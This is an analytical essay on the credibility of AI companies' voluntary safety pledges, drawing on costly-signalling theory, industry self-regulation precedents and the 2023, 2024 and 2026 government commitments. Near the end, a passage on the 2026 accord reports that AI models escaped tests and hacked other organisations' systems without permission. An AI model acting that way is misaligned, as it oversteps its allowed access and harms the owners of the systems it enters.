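If *P* is 100, the expected penalty is 30, and no careless company would sign without a right to amend. But if amendments are free, a careless company can sign at a cost of 1 and rewrite the pledge once it becomes inconvenient, which in effect reduces *P* to zero. A careful company would also do better to sign and amend, at a cost of 1, than to keep the pledge at a cost of 2.

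The pledge would be informative only if *A* also exceeded 5. Notice periods and outside approval can raise *A*, as can a public log of changes like Anthropic's, if people read it and object to what they find. Several companies have weakened their commitments, so the consequences of amending were evidently bearable for them.

Companies also have honest reasons to want this freedom, because they don't know what their promises will cost. A careful company might expect keeping the pledge to cost 2, but see a 20% chance that a race with competitors will raise the cost to 30. A pledge it could never break would cost it 7.6 on average. Signing is worth only 6, so it wouldn't sign, and the regulator might mistake it for a careless company. With *P* at 20 and no cheap way to amend the pledge, it would sign, because it could break the pledge in a race at an expected cost of 7, which lowers its average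 cost to 3. Careless companies still wouldn't sign, since doing so would cost them 7, more than the benefit of 6.

A severe but bearable penalty can thus work better than an absolute bar. But under such a penalty, some careful companies will eventually break their word, so a broken pledge doesn't prove that the company was careless when it signed.

### OpenAI and Anthropic in *Decoding Intentions*

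In October 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner applied this theory to AI in *Decoding Intentions*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Toner was also on OpenAI's board at the time. The study defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender would lose something if it backed down. This definition fits tied hands better than sunk costs, but the study covers both, along with two mechanisms that Quek had developed. Installment costs are fixed costs that the sender will incur in the future. Reducible costs are incurred at the start, but the sender can recover some of them by keeping its word.

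| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Does keeping the promise reduce the cost? | An example for AI from CSET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | At the start | No | Large investments in facilities for testing |
| Reducible costs | At the start | Yes | Investments in models that are easier to interpret |
| Installment costs | Later | No | Sustained verification of AI systems |
| Tied hands | Later | Yes, to nothing | Public commitments to test models |

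Frontier safety frameworks belong mostly in the last row, though the work of following one also involves the other kinds of cost.

The study compared how OpenAI and Anthropic handled releases in 2022 and 2023. OpenAI launched GPT-4 with a system card, a document that describes a model's risks and the company's tests for them. Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted the revenue Anthropic gave up as an installment cost, and thought the delay made its commitment to safety more credible. They contrasted the delay with the "frantic corner-cutting" that OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT seemed to have set off elsewhere.

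Anthropic's delay was probably better evidence than the system card. A careless company can write a system card without losing sales, but it would be unlikely to hold back a finished product. Outsiders couldn't see how much revenue Anthropic had lost, though, and a young company with few customers may have lost less than OpenAI would have.

Anthropic could also end the delay in releasing Claude whenever it chose. Quek notes that installment costs of this kind create a commitment problem, which the sender may need to solve by tying its hands. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, and the following year it advertised Claude 3.5 Sonnet as outperforming competitors' models. *ControlAI's Artificial Guarantees*, a campaign group's list of broken promises, contrasts this with a promise not to advance the state of the art, which it attributes to Anthropic. Whatever Anthropic had promised, an official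 who assumed the delay was a lasting policy would have been wrong.

In April 2026 Anthropic sent both kinds of signal at once. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that it published a 244-page system card for Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model from the public because it was so good at cybersecurity tasks. Selected partners got access first so they could strengthen their defences. Anthropic may have given up a lot of revenue, but the announcement also advertised how powerful its model was, and that publicity might also have attracted a much less careful company.

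*Decoding Intentions* became known mainly for a quarrel between Toner and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to a New York Times report summarised by Al-Sibai in *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*, Altman wrote in an email that he had reprimanded Toner, and that the paper was a danger to OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he added. Toner defended the paper as an academic study.

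Altman's point about board members fits the theory, since people expect a director to defend the company and will take a director's criticism more seriously than a competitor's. The email also suggests that he thought an outside assessment of OpenAI's safety signals could affect a regulator, even one whose investigation concerned data. But the paper may have been a pretext in a fight over who would control the board, as the pseudonymous writer Gwern, quoted in Willison (2023), saw it. In Hetzner (2024), *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, Toner says that Altman lied to other directors after the paper came out to push her off the board, and that the directors were already talking seriously about firing him by then.

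OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and he returned within days. In May 2026 Toner testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she attributed the dismissal to a broader pattern of secrecy and resistance to oversight, so the paper was at most one cause among several.

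This testimony matters more than the quarrel for judging the value of safety pledges. Tasha McCauley, another director who had voted to fire Altman, told the court that the board had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Neither woman is a neutral witness. But directors can question staff and dismiss the chief executive, and if even they had trouble finding out what was going on, an official who has only a published pledge may well have less than a 30% chance of catching a breach. If that chance were 10%, the penalty in the worked example would have to exceed 50.

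### What the model leaves out

The worked example has one regulator, but recruits, customers and investors also read real safety commitments. If a pledge helps with hiring and sales, careless companies have more reason to sign it. But people who joined a company because of its pledge may leave if the company breaks it, which raises *P*. Different readers can also draw different conclusions from the same act. When a company withholds a model, a regulator may take this as a sign of caution, while an investor takes it as a sign that the product is valuable.

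*CSET's Summary of Decoding Intentions* warns that companies may think about costs differently from governments and that not every signal is intentional. A company might delay a launch because it lacks the computers to serve customers, and an official could mistake the delay for a sacrifice made for safety.

The model also assumes that a company is either careful or careless and stays that way. In an Economist article that Hetzner quotes, Toner and McCauley wrote that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". If they are right, a signature may be good evidence about a company when it signs but poor evidence a few years later, when it has new managers and much more money at stake.

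Finally, officials may not draw the conclusions that the model predicts. Quek ran four experiments with 1,707 American adults, who read about an imaginary country that threatened war and judged whether it would carry out the threat. With sunk costs, tied hands and installment costs, people found a low-cost threat no more credible than a costless one, and only a high cost increased credibility. Reducible costs increased it even when they were low. In an earlier experiment by Quek, players with more resolve were more likely to pay for a signal, but the other players were just as likely to give way without a signal as with one.

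Quek's participants were members of the public, but Quek cites another study in which members of an elite responded to costly signals much as the public did. If regulators react similarly, they may judge a promise by how much it visibly hurts the company. That would be a mistake, because how informative a promise is depends on how much it would hurt a careless company. In the worked example, a pledge that nobody can break is perfectly informative even though it costs careful companies only 2.

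Officials can also make the opposite mistake and trust a pledge that every company would have signed. With *P* at 10, a regulator who believed the pledge would treat all signers as careful when 60% of them were not. The pledge would then influence policy without giving the regulator any information, as critics of safety commitments fear.

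## How earlier industries used self-regulation to hold off laws

A company's promise can hold off a law even if officials learn nothing from it. People campaign for laws when they are worried enough, so a company that removes some of the worry may prevent a campaign from starting. Private action that makes a new law less likely or less strict is called forestalling. Other American industries did this long before AI companies existed, and for several of them the record now covers what the companies promised, what they did afterwards and which laws passed anyway.

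### Doing just enough

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model self-regulation as a three-stage game in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. An industry first decides how much pollution to clean up voluntarily. Citizens then decide whether to organise, which takes time and money. If they do, both sides try to influence the government, which sets a binding rule. Because the industry moves first, it can work out how much cleanup would leave citizens with too little to gain from organising.

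Suppose a law would cut pollution by 40 units, each worth 1 to the citizens who might campaign for it. A campaign costs them 24 and has an 80% chance of success. If the industry does nothing, their expected net gain is 0.8 × 40 − 24 = 8, so they campaign. If the industry has already cut pollution by 10 units, the law would add only 30. The expected gain is then 0.8 × 30 = 24, which only equals the cost, so citizens have no reason to start. By cutting 10 units, the industry has avoided an 80% chance of having to cut 40.

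Here the industry keeps citizens out of politics by making them better off, whereas in ordinary models of market entry a company keeps a rival out by making entry less attractive. Citizens end up with 10 in this example, compared with 8 from a campaign, and the industry gains too. Maxwell and colleagues set out conditions under which self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, counting what both sides would have spent on influencing policy.

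The public can also lose. If the industry announces a cut of 10 units but cuts only 2, and nobody can tell, citizens get 2 when a campaign would have brought them 8. The calculation also leaves out people who would have benefited from the law without campaigning for it. If the pollution harms them equally, the law would have been worth 32 to them on average, while the voluntary cut is worth 10. So the public is safest when citizens can check what the industry did, and when the people who might campaign bear most of the harm.

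The model predicts that an industry will do more when campaigning gets cheaper. If a campaign cost 16, the industry would have to cut pollution by 20 units to prevent it. If it cost 32 or more, the industry would not need to cut pollution at all. Maxwell and colleagues tested the prediction on American companies' releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat of regulation. Releases fell more where membership was higher. But members may also complain to factory managers, or vote for officials who enforce existing laws more strictly, so companies may have had reasons to clean up besides forestalling new laws.

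### Whether modest promises reduce demand for laws

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), Malhotra, Monin and Tomz ran experiments to measure how three groups that demand environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded when companies adopted voluntary environmental programmes. Audubon, a bird conservation organisation, helped with the study of activists.

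Fairly modest voluntary programmes made ordinary voters, activists and officials less inclined to seek much stricter government rules, even though activists and officials know more than voters about how little such programmes can require. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry joined, which makes sense because even one company outside the programme gives people a reason to want a law.

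These results are probably better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size in politics, because an answer in an experiment is much easier to change than a vote in a legislature. In other experiments, news that companies had changed their practices sometimes increased support for legislation instead of reducing it, depending on people's political views. A company that voluntarily restricts its own product to forestall a law may convince people that the product needs restricting.

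### Cigarettes

Cigarette makers had to worry about losing customers before Congress became much of a threat. In late 1953 the American press reported that researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar. On 4 January 1954 the main tobacco companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" as an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They said they accepted people's health as a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and promised to pay for research into smoking and health and to cooperate with public health authorities.

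The tobacco companies paid for research, but they also spent decades publicly disputing that smoking caused disease, while their own scientists privately accepted much of the evidence. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found that the major companies had conspired to deceive the public, and she treated the 1954 Frank Statement as an early part of the scheme. Congress passed no law on smoking and health for 11 years after the statement, but it had shown little interest in one in 1954, so the statement probably did more to keep smokers buying cigarettes than to prevent legislation.

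The threat of regulation was much clearer ten years later. In January 1964 the US Surgeon General reported that smoking caused lung cancer in men. Within days the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed requiring health warnings on cigarette packs and in advertisements. In April the manufacturers announced an advertising code. They would stop advertising in student publications, use no models who looked younger than 25, and make no health claims without approval from an administrator. They hired Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, as the administrator, who could fine them up to $100,000.

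Congress intervened before the FTC's rule took effect and replaced it with a weaker one. The Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965 required cigarette packs to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health", but barred the FTC from requiring one in advertisements until mid-1969. It also preempted state law, so states couldn't require their own warnings.

The cigarette companies' advertising code gave their allies in Congress a reason to leave advertising alone, though members from tobacco-growing states were powerful and might have won the same terms without it. In 1967 the FTC told Congress that self-regulation had failed and that teenagers were still seeing a great deal of cigarette advertising. No fine imposed by Robert Meyner, the code's administrator, ever became public.

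Congress eventually banned cigarette advertisements on radio and television from January 1971. By then the companies had their own reasons to accept a ban. Since 1967, broadcasters had been required to give free time to anti-smoking messages, and these largely disappeared along with the advertisements.

### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas escaped from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Congress responded in 1986 with a law that made American factories publish their releases of toxic chemicals each year. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Most people didn't distinguish between chemical companies, so careful firms suffered for the accidents of careless ones.

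In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main American trade association, adopted a programme called Responsible Care. Every member had to accept ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain activities but set no targets. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without stating an amount, and King and Lenox point out that a company could have met it by using less paper in its offices.

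Companies assessed their own progress each year and sent the results, signed by the chief executive, to the association. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox wrote, and a board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law also limited how far competitors could punish one another.

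Self-regulation could plausibly have improved companies' conduct, since chief executives might shame one another at meetings and engineers might learn better methods from those at other companies. But dirty companies might also have joined to hide among cleaner ones. The underlying difficulty, as Lenox (2004) explains in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, is that the whole industry often suffers when self-regulation fails, so each company is tempted to leave the work to the others.

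Data disclosed under the 1986 law allowed King and Lenox to track emissions from 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, because the inventory includes both phosgene, a chemical weapon, and food colouring, so total weight would be a poor measure of harm. They then estimated how much a factory would normally emit given its size and branch of the industry, and scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

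Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable firms when the programme began, and they improved more slowly between 1990 and 1996. This doesn't prove that the programme held them back, because the gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms that their data didn't capture. That test was weak, however, because it relied only on the few firms that joined or left during the period. King and Lenox are cautious about saying that Responsible Care slowed its members' improvement, but more confident that it didn't speed it up.

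The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same years. Non-members began to improve faster after 1990, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. If so, Responsible Care did more to protect its members from criticism than to change what they did.

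A later study covering a longer period found worse results for the programme. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) examined 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for companies choosing whether to join. It estimates that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the difference is equal to roughly four years of that decline.

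By contrast, the same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, estimate in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants by 69%. Members' plants had 1.59 serious accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants, but companies with more dangerous plants may have been likelier to join. After correcting for this, they estimate that members would have had 4.31 accidents per 100 plants without the programme and had 1.32 with it.

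This estimate is uncertain. It is significant only at the 10% level, and the study found no significant effect on fatal accidents. The method also requires a variable that influences whether a company joins but doesn't directly affect its accidents. The economists used the share of a company's toxic releases that counted as hazardous air pollutants. Companies with a high share had to reduce those pollutants by law anyway, so joining cost them less. The method fails if that share is related to safety in a way the other variables don't account for.

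If both findings are right, the most likely explanation is financial. An explosion can bring a company lawsuits, higher insurance premiums and perhaps the loss of the plant, and managers can prevent many accidents by being more careful. Reducing pollution usually takes expensive new equipment and mostly benefits the people downwind. Responsible Care seems to have helped companies do what was already in their interest.

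Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, did not hold off new laws for long. In 1990, soon after the programme began in the United States, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to add new duties on toxic air pollution and preventing chemical accidents. Those duties might have been stricter without Responsible Care, but there is no good way to tell.

### Privacy seals

Online privacy comes closest to showing officials delaying a law because of what companies had promised. In June 1998 the Federal Trade Commission reported that only 14% of American commercial websites told visitors anything about how they collected information, and that voluntary efforts had "fallen short". It asked Congress for a law to protect children, and Congress passed one within four months. For adults, the Commission gave the industry more time, though it described a law that Congress could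 adopt if self-regulation failed.

The internet industry's main form of self-regulation was the privacy seal, a badge a website could display if it met a private organisation's standards. The best-known issuer was TRUSTe. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, reports that the companies behind TRUSTe preferred private certification to the regulation the FTC was threatening.

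A year later, the FTC's chairman, Robert Pitofsky, told a House subcommittee that a general privacy law was "not appropriate at this time". His testimony, the FTC's *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999), praised the companies' "substantial effort and commitment" and called the seals particularly promising. His evidence was mixed. In one industry-funded survey of busy websites, 66% disclosed something about their practices, but only 10% addressed all four principles the FTC considered essential, including letting people see the data held on them. TRUSTe had just over 500 members, and its main competitor had 42. One of the four commissioners dissented in part.

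In May 2000, after conducting its own survey, the FTC (2000) reversed the position it had taken less than a year earlier and told Congress that legislation was necessary. But the commissioners were divided, a new administration took office in 2001, and the next chairman preferred to enforce existing laws. Congress did not pass the general law that the FTC had recommended.

This is fairly strong evidence of forestalling, because the children's law shows how quickly Congress could act in 1998 when the FTC asked. The comparison isn't perfect, since hardly anyone lobbies against protecting children, and a law for everyone would have affected many more businesses. Even so, the FTC had a law in mind, postponed it and gave the industry's efforts as a reason. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a later model of companies, activists and regulators, likewise finds that self-regulation saves administrative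 costs but causes delay. Here, a delay of a year or two lasted through the period when the agency most wanted a law.

Edelman (2011) found in *Adverse Selection in Online 'Trust' Certifications and Search Results* that websites with TRUSTe's seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited websites automatically, gave each one a separate email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed programs from the sites to check for spyware. In Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*, an analysis of more than 500,000 popular sites, 5.4% of those with the seal were untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

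As a signal, a seal is good news only if trustworthy sites are more likely than untrustworthy ones to have it. Here, untrustworthy sites were more likely to have it. A visitor who knew these figures would have put the chance that a site was safe at 97.5% without the seal and 94.6% with it, whereas a pledge everyone signs would have left the estimate unchanged.

TRUSTe had little incentive to be strict, because the sites it certified paid its fees and it lost income if it refused or expelled them. At first it required only that a site have a privacy policy, whatever the policy said. Edelman found that TRUSTe had reported two revocations in ten years and had not required any site to change in response to the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003. Esther Dyson, who helped found TRUSTe, said it lacked the "moral courage" to criticise violations.

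TRUSTe (2006) disputed Edelman's conclusion, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn a seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It could also have objected that SiteAdvisor measured spam and spyware, which overlap only partly with TRUSTe's privacy rules, and that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. But Edelman found that BBBOnLine, a competing seal with somewhat stricter requirements, did give some evidence that a site was trustworthy, so the problem seems to have been TRUSTe's standards rather than seals in general. In 2014 TRUSTe settled FTC charges that it had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual checks it claimed to carry out.

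### Nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stopped issuing new operating licences for a time. A presidential commission criticised both the industry and the NRC, and recommended that the industry set and police its own standards of excellence. By the end of the year the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

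INPO sends teams, including staff from other companies' plants, to inspect how each plant is run. It grades the plants and tells the industry's chief executives how they compare. Joseph Rees described this system in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), whose title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could destroy the whole industry. According to King and Lenox, Rees found that INPO had been highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

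Unlike Responsible Care, INPO could also call on the NRC, which can carry out its own inspections. INPO generally keeps its findings confidential, but King and Lenox report that it had twice shown an assessment to the NRC, and that in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. They quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". A plant manager who ignored INPO's advice had to consider that the NRC might find out and act.

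The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without getting much improvement. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the owner's board that the problems went up to senior management, and the company's leaders soon left. Peer pressure had been too weak by itself, but it became effective once the plant was losing money every day.

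Public regulation grew at the same time, which makes INPO's own contribution hard to measure. The NRC imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and some of the improvement in safety must have come from those. INPO's accreditation of training programmes did hold off one rule. In 1985 the NRC decided to rely on it instead of issuing binding regulations. A federal appeals court ruled in 1990 that Congress had required binding regulations, and the NRC issued a training rule in 1993. An industry can therefore police itself seriously and still use its self-policing to avoid regulation.

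### Why nuclear power did better

The obvious difference is that someone outside the nuclear industry could punish a company that ignored its promises. King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties from "informed outsiders", who are independent of the industry but know enough to judge it. The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, which examined the Australian version of Responsible Care, likewise suggests that most companies may comply voluntarily only if someone forces the remaining few to comply.

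Inspection alone may not be enough. From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to get independent certification. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* compared 1,460 facilities before and after the change and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. But auditors can do little about the faults they find if nobody will act on their reports. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King lists clear and impartial evaluation as one ingredient of programmes that work. Another is coercion, by non-governmental organisations or through the threat of government regulation.

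Nuclear companies also had more to gain from keeping their promises. A meltdown destroys a very expensive plant, so INPO's members already wanted the safety it asked of them, just as chemical companies in Responsible Care already wanted to prevent accidents. Nuclear companies hardly competed with each other, since most sold electricity in their own regions at prices that regulators set. A company could therefore teach another how to run a reactor safely without losing customers.

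Nuclear power is a single case that differs from the others in all these respects at once, so it can't show whether an industry with a strong regulator but fierce competition would do as well. The chemical industry offers better evidence on that point because its accident and pollution records come from the same companies under the same codes. The difference between the two records suggests that self-regulation is least useful where a company can save money by leaving the harm to others, which is also where people most need a law.

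### How far AI companies resemble these industries

Tobacco is probably the least useful of these four cases for thinking about AI, although critics often compare technology companies with tobacco firms. AI companies can add safeguards to a model and still sell it, whereas a cigarette company could not make its main product safe, so it could hardly have stayed in business if it had kept a promise to put health first.

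AI is closer to nuclear power in the number of companies and in the danger that one company's accident would bring strict rules for all of them. But AI companies compete hard for customers, staff and investors, and they don't need a federal licence to run a model in the United States. If they formed their own version of INPO, no regulator like the NRC would back it. Their reputations may also be less closely tied than those of nuclear operators, since a company that sells itself as the careful one, as Anthropic does, could gain customers from a competitor's accident.

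The chemical industry may be the best guide to which promises AI companies will keep. If AI companies follow the same pattern, they will probably be fairly reliable about protecting their models from theft, because a stolen model is a loss to the company that built it. They will probably be less reliable about promises to delay or withhold a profitable model when most of the danger would fall on other people. Liability and bad publicity could narrow this gap, as they did for chemical accidents.

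Checking whether AI companies keep their safety commitments will be much harder than it was for chemical companies. King and Lenox could compare thousands of factories because a law required all of them to report the same substances every year, and they thought a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. AI companies choose many of their own tests and change them as models improve. The worst outcomes they promise to prevent may never happen, or may happen only once, even at a careless company, so a good record over a few years is weak evidence of how careful a company has been.

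AI companies may also find it harder to hold off laws than these industries did. Most frontier safety frameworks cover only one company, and Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced demand for laws most when a whole industry joined. A company that warns in its framework that its own product could help to cause a catastrophe might well make people want a law more.

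## Safety pledges signed with governments in place of AI laws

A government pledge comes closer to covering a whole industry than a frontier safety framework does, because several competitors sign the same text. It also gives officials a stake in the commitments, since a president who has persuaded companies to promise something will want the promise to look adequate. Officials do not have to defend a policy that a company wrote for itself. The leading AI companies have signed three government pledges since 2023.

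| | White House commitments, 2023 | Seoul commitments, 2024 | White House accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Seven companies in July, eight more in September, Apple a year later | 16 companies, later 20 | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia |
| Main duties | Test models, protect them from theft, publish reports on them | Set limits on severe risks and publish a safety framework | Internal controls, an internal checking team, an outside auditor, a board committee |
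| Deadline | None | February 2025, for the framework | None at signing; the companies later agreed on 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Enforcer | None | None | None |
| Future law | The pledge lasts until regulation on the same issues | Not mentioned | Codification "may make sense" over time |
| Binding proposals at the time | The EU's AI Act; a Senate plan for licensing | The EU's AI Act; California's SB 1047 | Several Senate bills, and talks on another |

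Microsoft signed in 2023 and 2024 but not in 2026. xAI, which Musk had announced only days before the first pledge, joined at Seoul.

### Eight promises to the Biden White House

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made the first pledge on 21 July 2023. IBM, Nvidia, Palantir and five others joined on 12 September. The White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, the September text, contains eight promises. The companies would have staff and outsiders attack their models to find weaknesses (red-teaming). They would share information about risks, protect the weights of unreleased models (the numbers that make up a trained model), and reward outsiders who reported faults. They would help people recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish a report on each significant new model. They would also research harms such as discrimination, and build AI that helps with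 problems such as cancer and climate change.

These promises differ greatly in what they demand. The last only commits companies to do more of their existing work, and the promise to "invest in cybersecurity" sets no amount. The promise on model weights is firmer because it limits access to people whose jobs require it. The promise to publish reports is also firmer because the reports must include tests for dangerous capabilities, but a company may leave out results it judges irresponsible to disclose.

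Promises that mention particular models cover only those more powerful overall than the best model the company already had. The July version instead compared new models with the whole industry's frontier, and its examples included GPT-4 and Claude 2. Neither version required companies to test or report on models they were already selling. A new model that was cheaper and slightly weaker than a company's best could also be exempt, however many people used it.

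In the White House text, the companies said they intended the pledge to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". This appears to make the pledge a stopgap, which seems inconsistent with a plan to prevent regulation altogether. But the companies could easily abandon that intention, and the clause doesn't specify whose regulations count. The EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 each cover some of the same issues, so a company could argue that either law had released it from part of the pledge, even if the law required less than that part did.

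The pledge did not stop the AI Act, on which the European Parliament had adopted its position in June 2023. In September 2023, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a plan to license the makers of powerful models, but Congress never passed it. It is doubtful that the pledge contributed to this, because the White House presented it as a first step and announced at the same time that it was drafting an executive order and would seek legislation. President Biden signed the order on 30 October. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the government, so part of what the companies had promised became a legal duty within about 100 days.

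President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The 2023 clause does not cover a rule that comes into force and is later revoked. A company could say that its promise to share safety information lapsed in 2023, or that the promise never stopped applying.

### What the compliance scores measure

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the most thorough check on the 2023 pledge in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They turned the eight promises into a detailed rubric and scored 16 signatories on what each had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

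A company may score zero for security because it protects its models badly, or because it withholds details that could help thieves. The second explanation is probably right for some of these companies, since they have their own reasons to guard against theft. Public disclosures can't show which explanation is correct. A company can also score too well, because a good description of a testing programme earns credit even if the tests are poor. Some of the eight promises, though, require disclosure, and a company that promised public reports and didn't publish them broke its promise, whatever it did in private.

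The scores also don't measure how much the pledge changed companies' behavior. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before it signed, so some of its 83% reflects practices it already had. Several of the low-scoring September signatories mainly sold software built on other companies' models and may have had less to report.

The study's limits matter less to an official deciding whether to rely on the pledge than to a historian, because officials without inspection powers see roughly what Wang and colleagues saw. Two years after the first signatures, such officials could have confirmed about half of what the average company had promised.

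### The Seoul commitments and their deadline

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024. Sixteen companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI, Mistral AI of France, Zhipu AI of China and Samsung. Unlike the 2023 pledge, the commitments set a deadline. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

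The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, and explain what the company would do as a model approached them. The signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. No other promise in the three pledges goes as far. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company that set them very high could keep the promise without ever having to stop. The companies could also change their approach as the science developed if they explained the change publicly.

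The deadline had a visible effect, with Meta, Microsoft and Amazon publishing frameworks in the first ten days of February 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the non-profit evaluator METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, out of 20 signatories by then. Mistral AI and Zhipu AI were among the signatories without one. xAI published a draft by the deadline and promised a final version within three months, but did not publish it until August.

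It is harder to establish whether the companies then did what they had written. The one prominent dispute concerned Google, which released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its safety documentation for the model only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was keeping them. The dispute ended without a ruling because neither host government had given anyone the job of deciding such cases.

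The Seoul pledge looks like a weak way to hold off laws. On the day it was announced, the EU's member states gave the AI Act its final approval and the California Senate passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety plans from developers of the largest models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, but his main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost instead of by how risky their uses were. South Korea, one of the pledge's two hosts, passed a binding AI law in December.

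### What the six companies signed in 2026

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, formally titled the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", is one page long, with signatures on a second. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency ANI carried by webindia123, quotes much of the text. The first of the accord's four "layers" is a set of internal controls. Companies are to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, with attention to cyberattacks and to biological and chemical threats. They are also to ensure that their models do not hack into systems.

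That last duty was a response to recent embarrassing incidents. Mascellino notes that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. On the day of the signing, according to Basu, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord's second layer, an internal team that checks the controls and makes sure faults are fixed, is aimed at roughly that kind of failure, but it would help only if executives listened to the team.

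The third layer is an independent auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended". Since the company decides what it intends, an auditor could honestly approve weak controls that worked as designed. The choice of auditor is also a problem. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. The firm Desai runs sells accredited AI assurance and might well gain from stricter rules about who may do this work. But the worry seems reasonable given the record of TRUSTe, the privacy seal that depended on fees from the websites it certified.

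Under the fourth layer, a committee of independent directors receives reports from the auditors and from the teams that run the controls. As ANI and Mascellino describe them, none of the layers requires a company to publish anything, whereas in 2023 the companies promised public reports on their models. The 2026 text offers the public "confidence that the technology is operating as intended", but the documents that might justify this confidence go to the board. Anyone repeating the study by Wang and colleagues for the accord would have much less to score.

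The accord is also less definite about regulation than the 2023 pledge, which was written on the assumption that regulation would come. The signatories say only that "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." They promise more in one respect, because they commit to the four layers with no end date, whether or not a law requires them. However, nobody is responsible for enforcing the commitment. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing".

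### The dates that came later

Within days of the signing, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among its members. The task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

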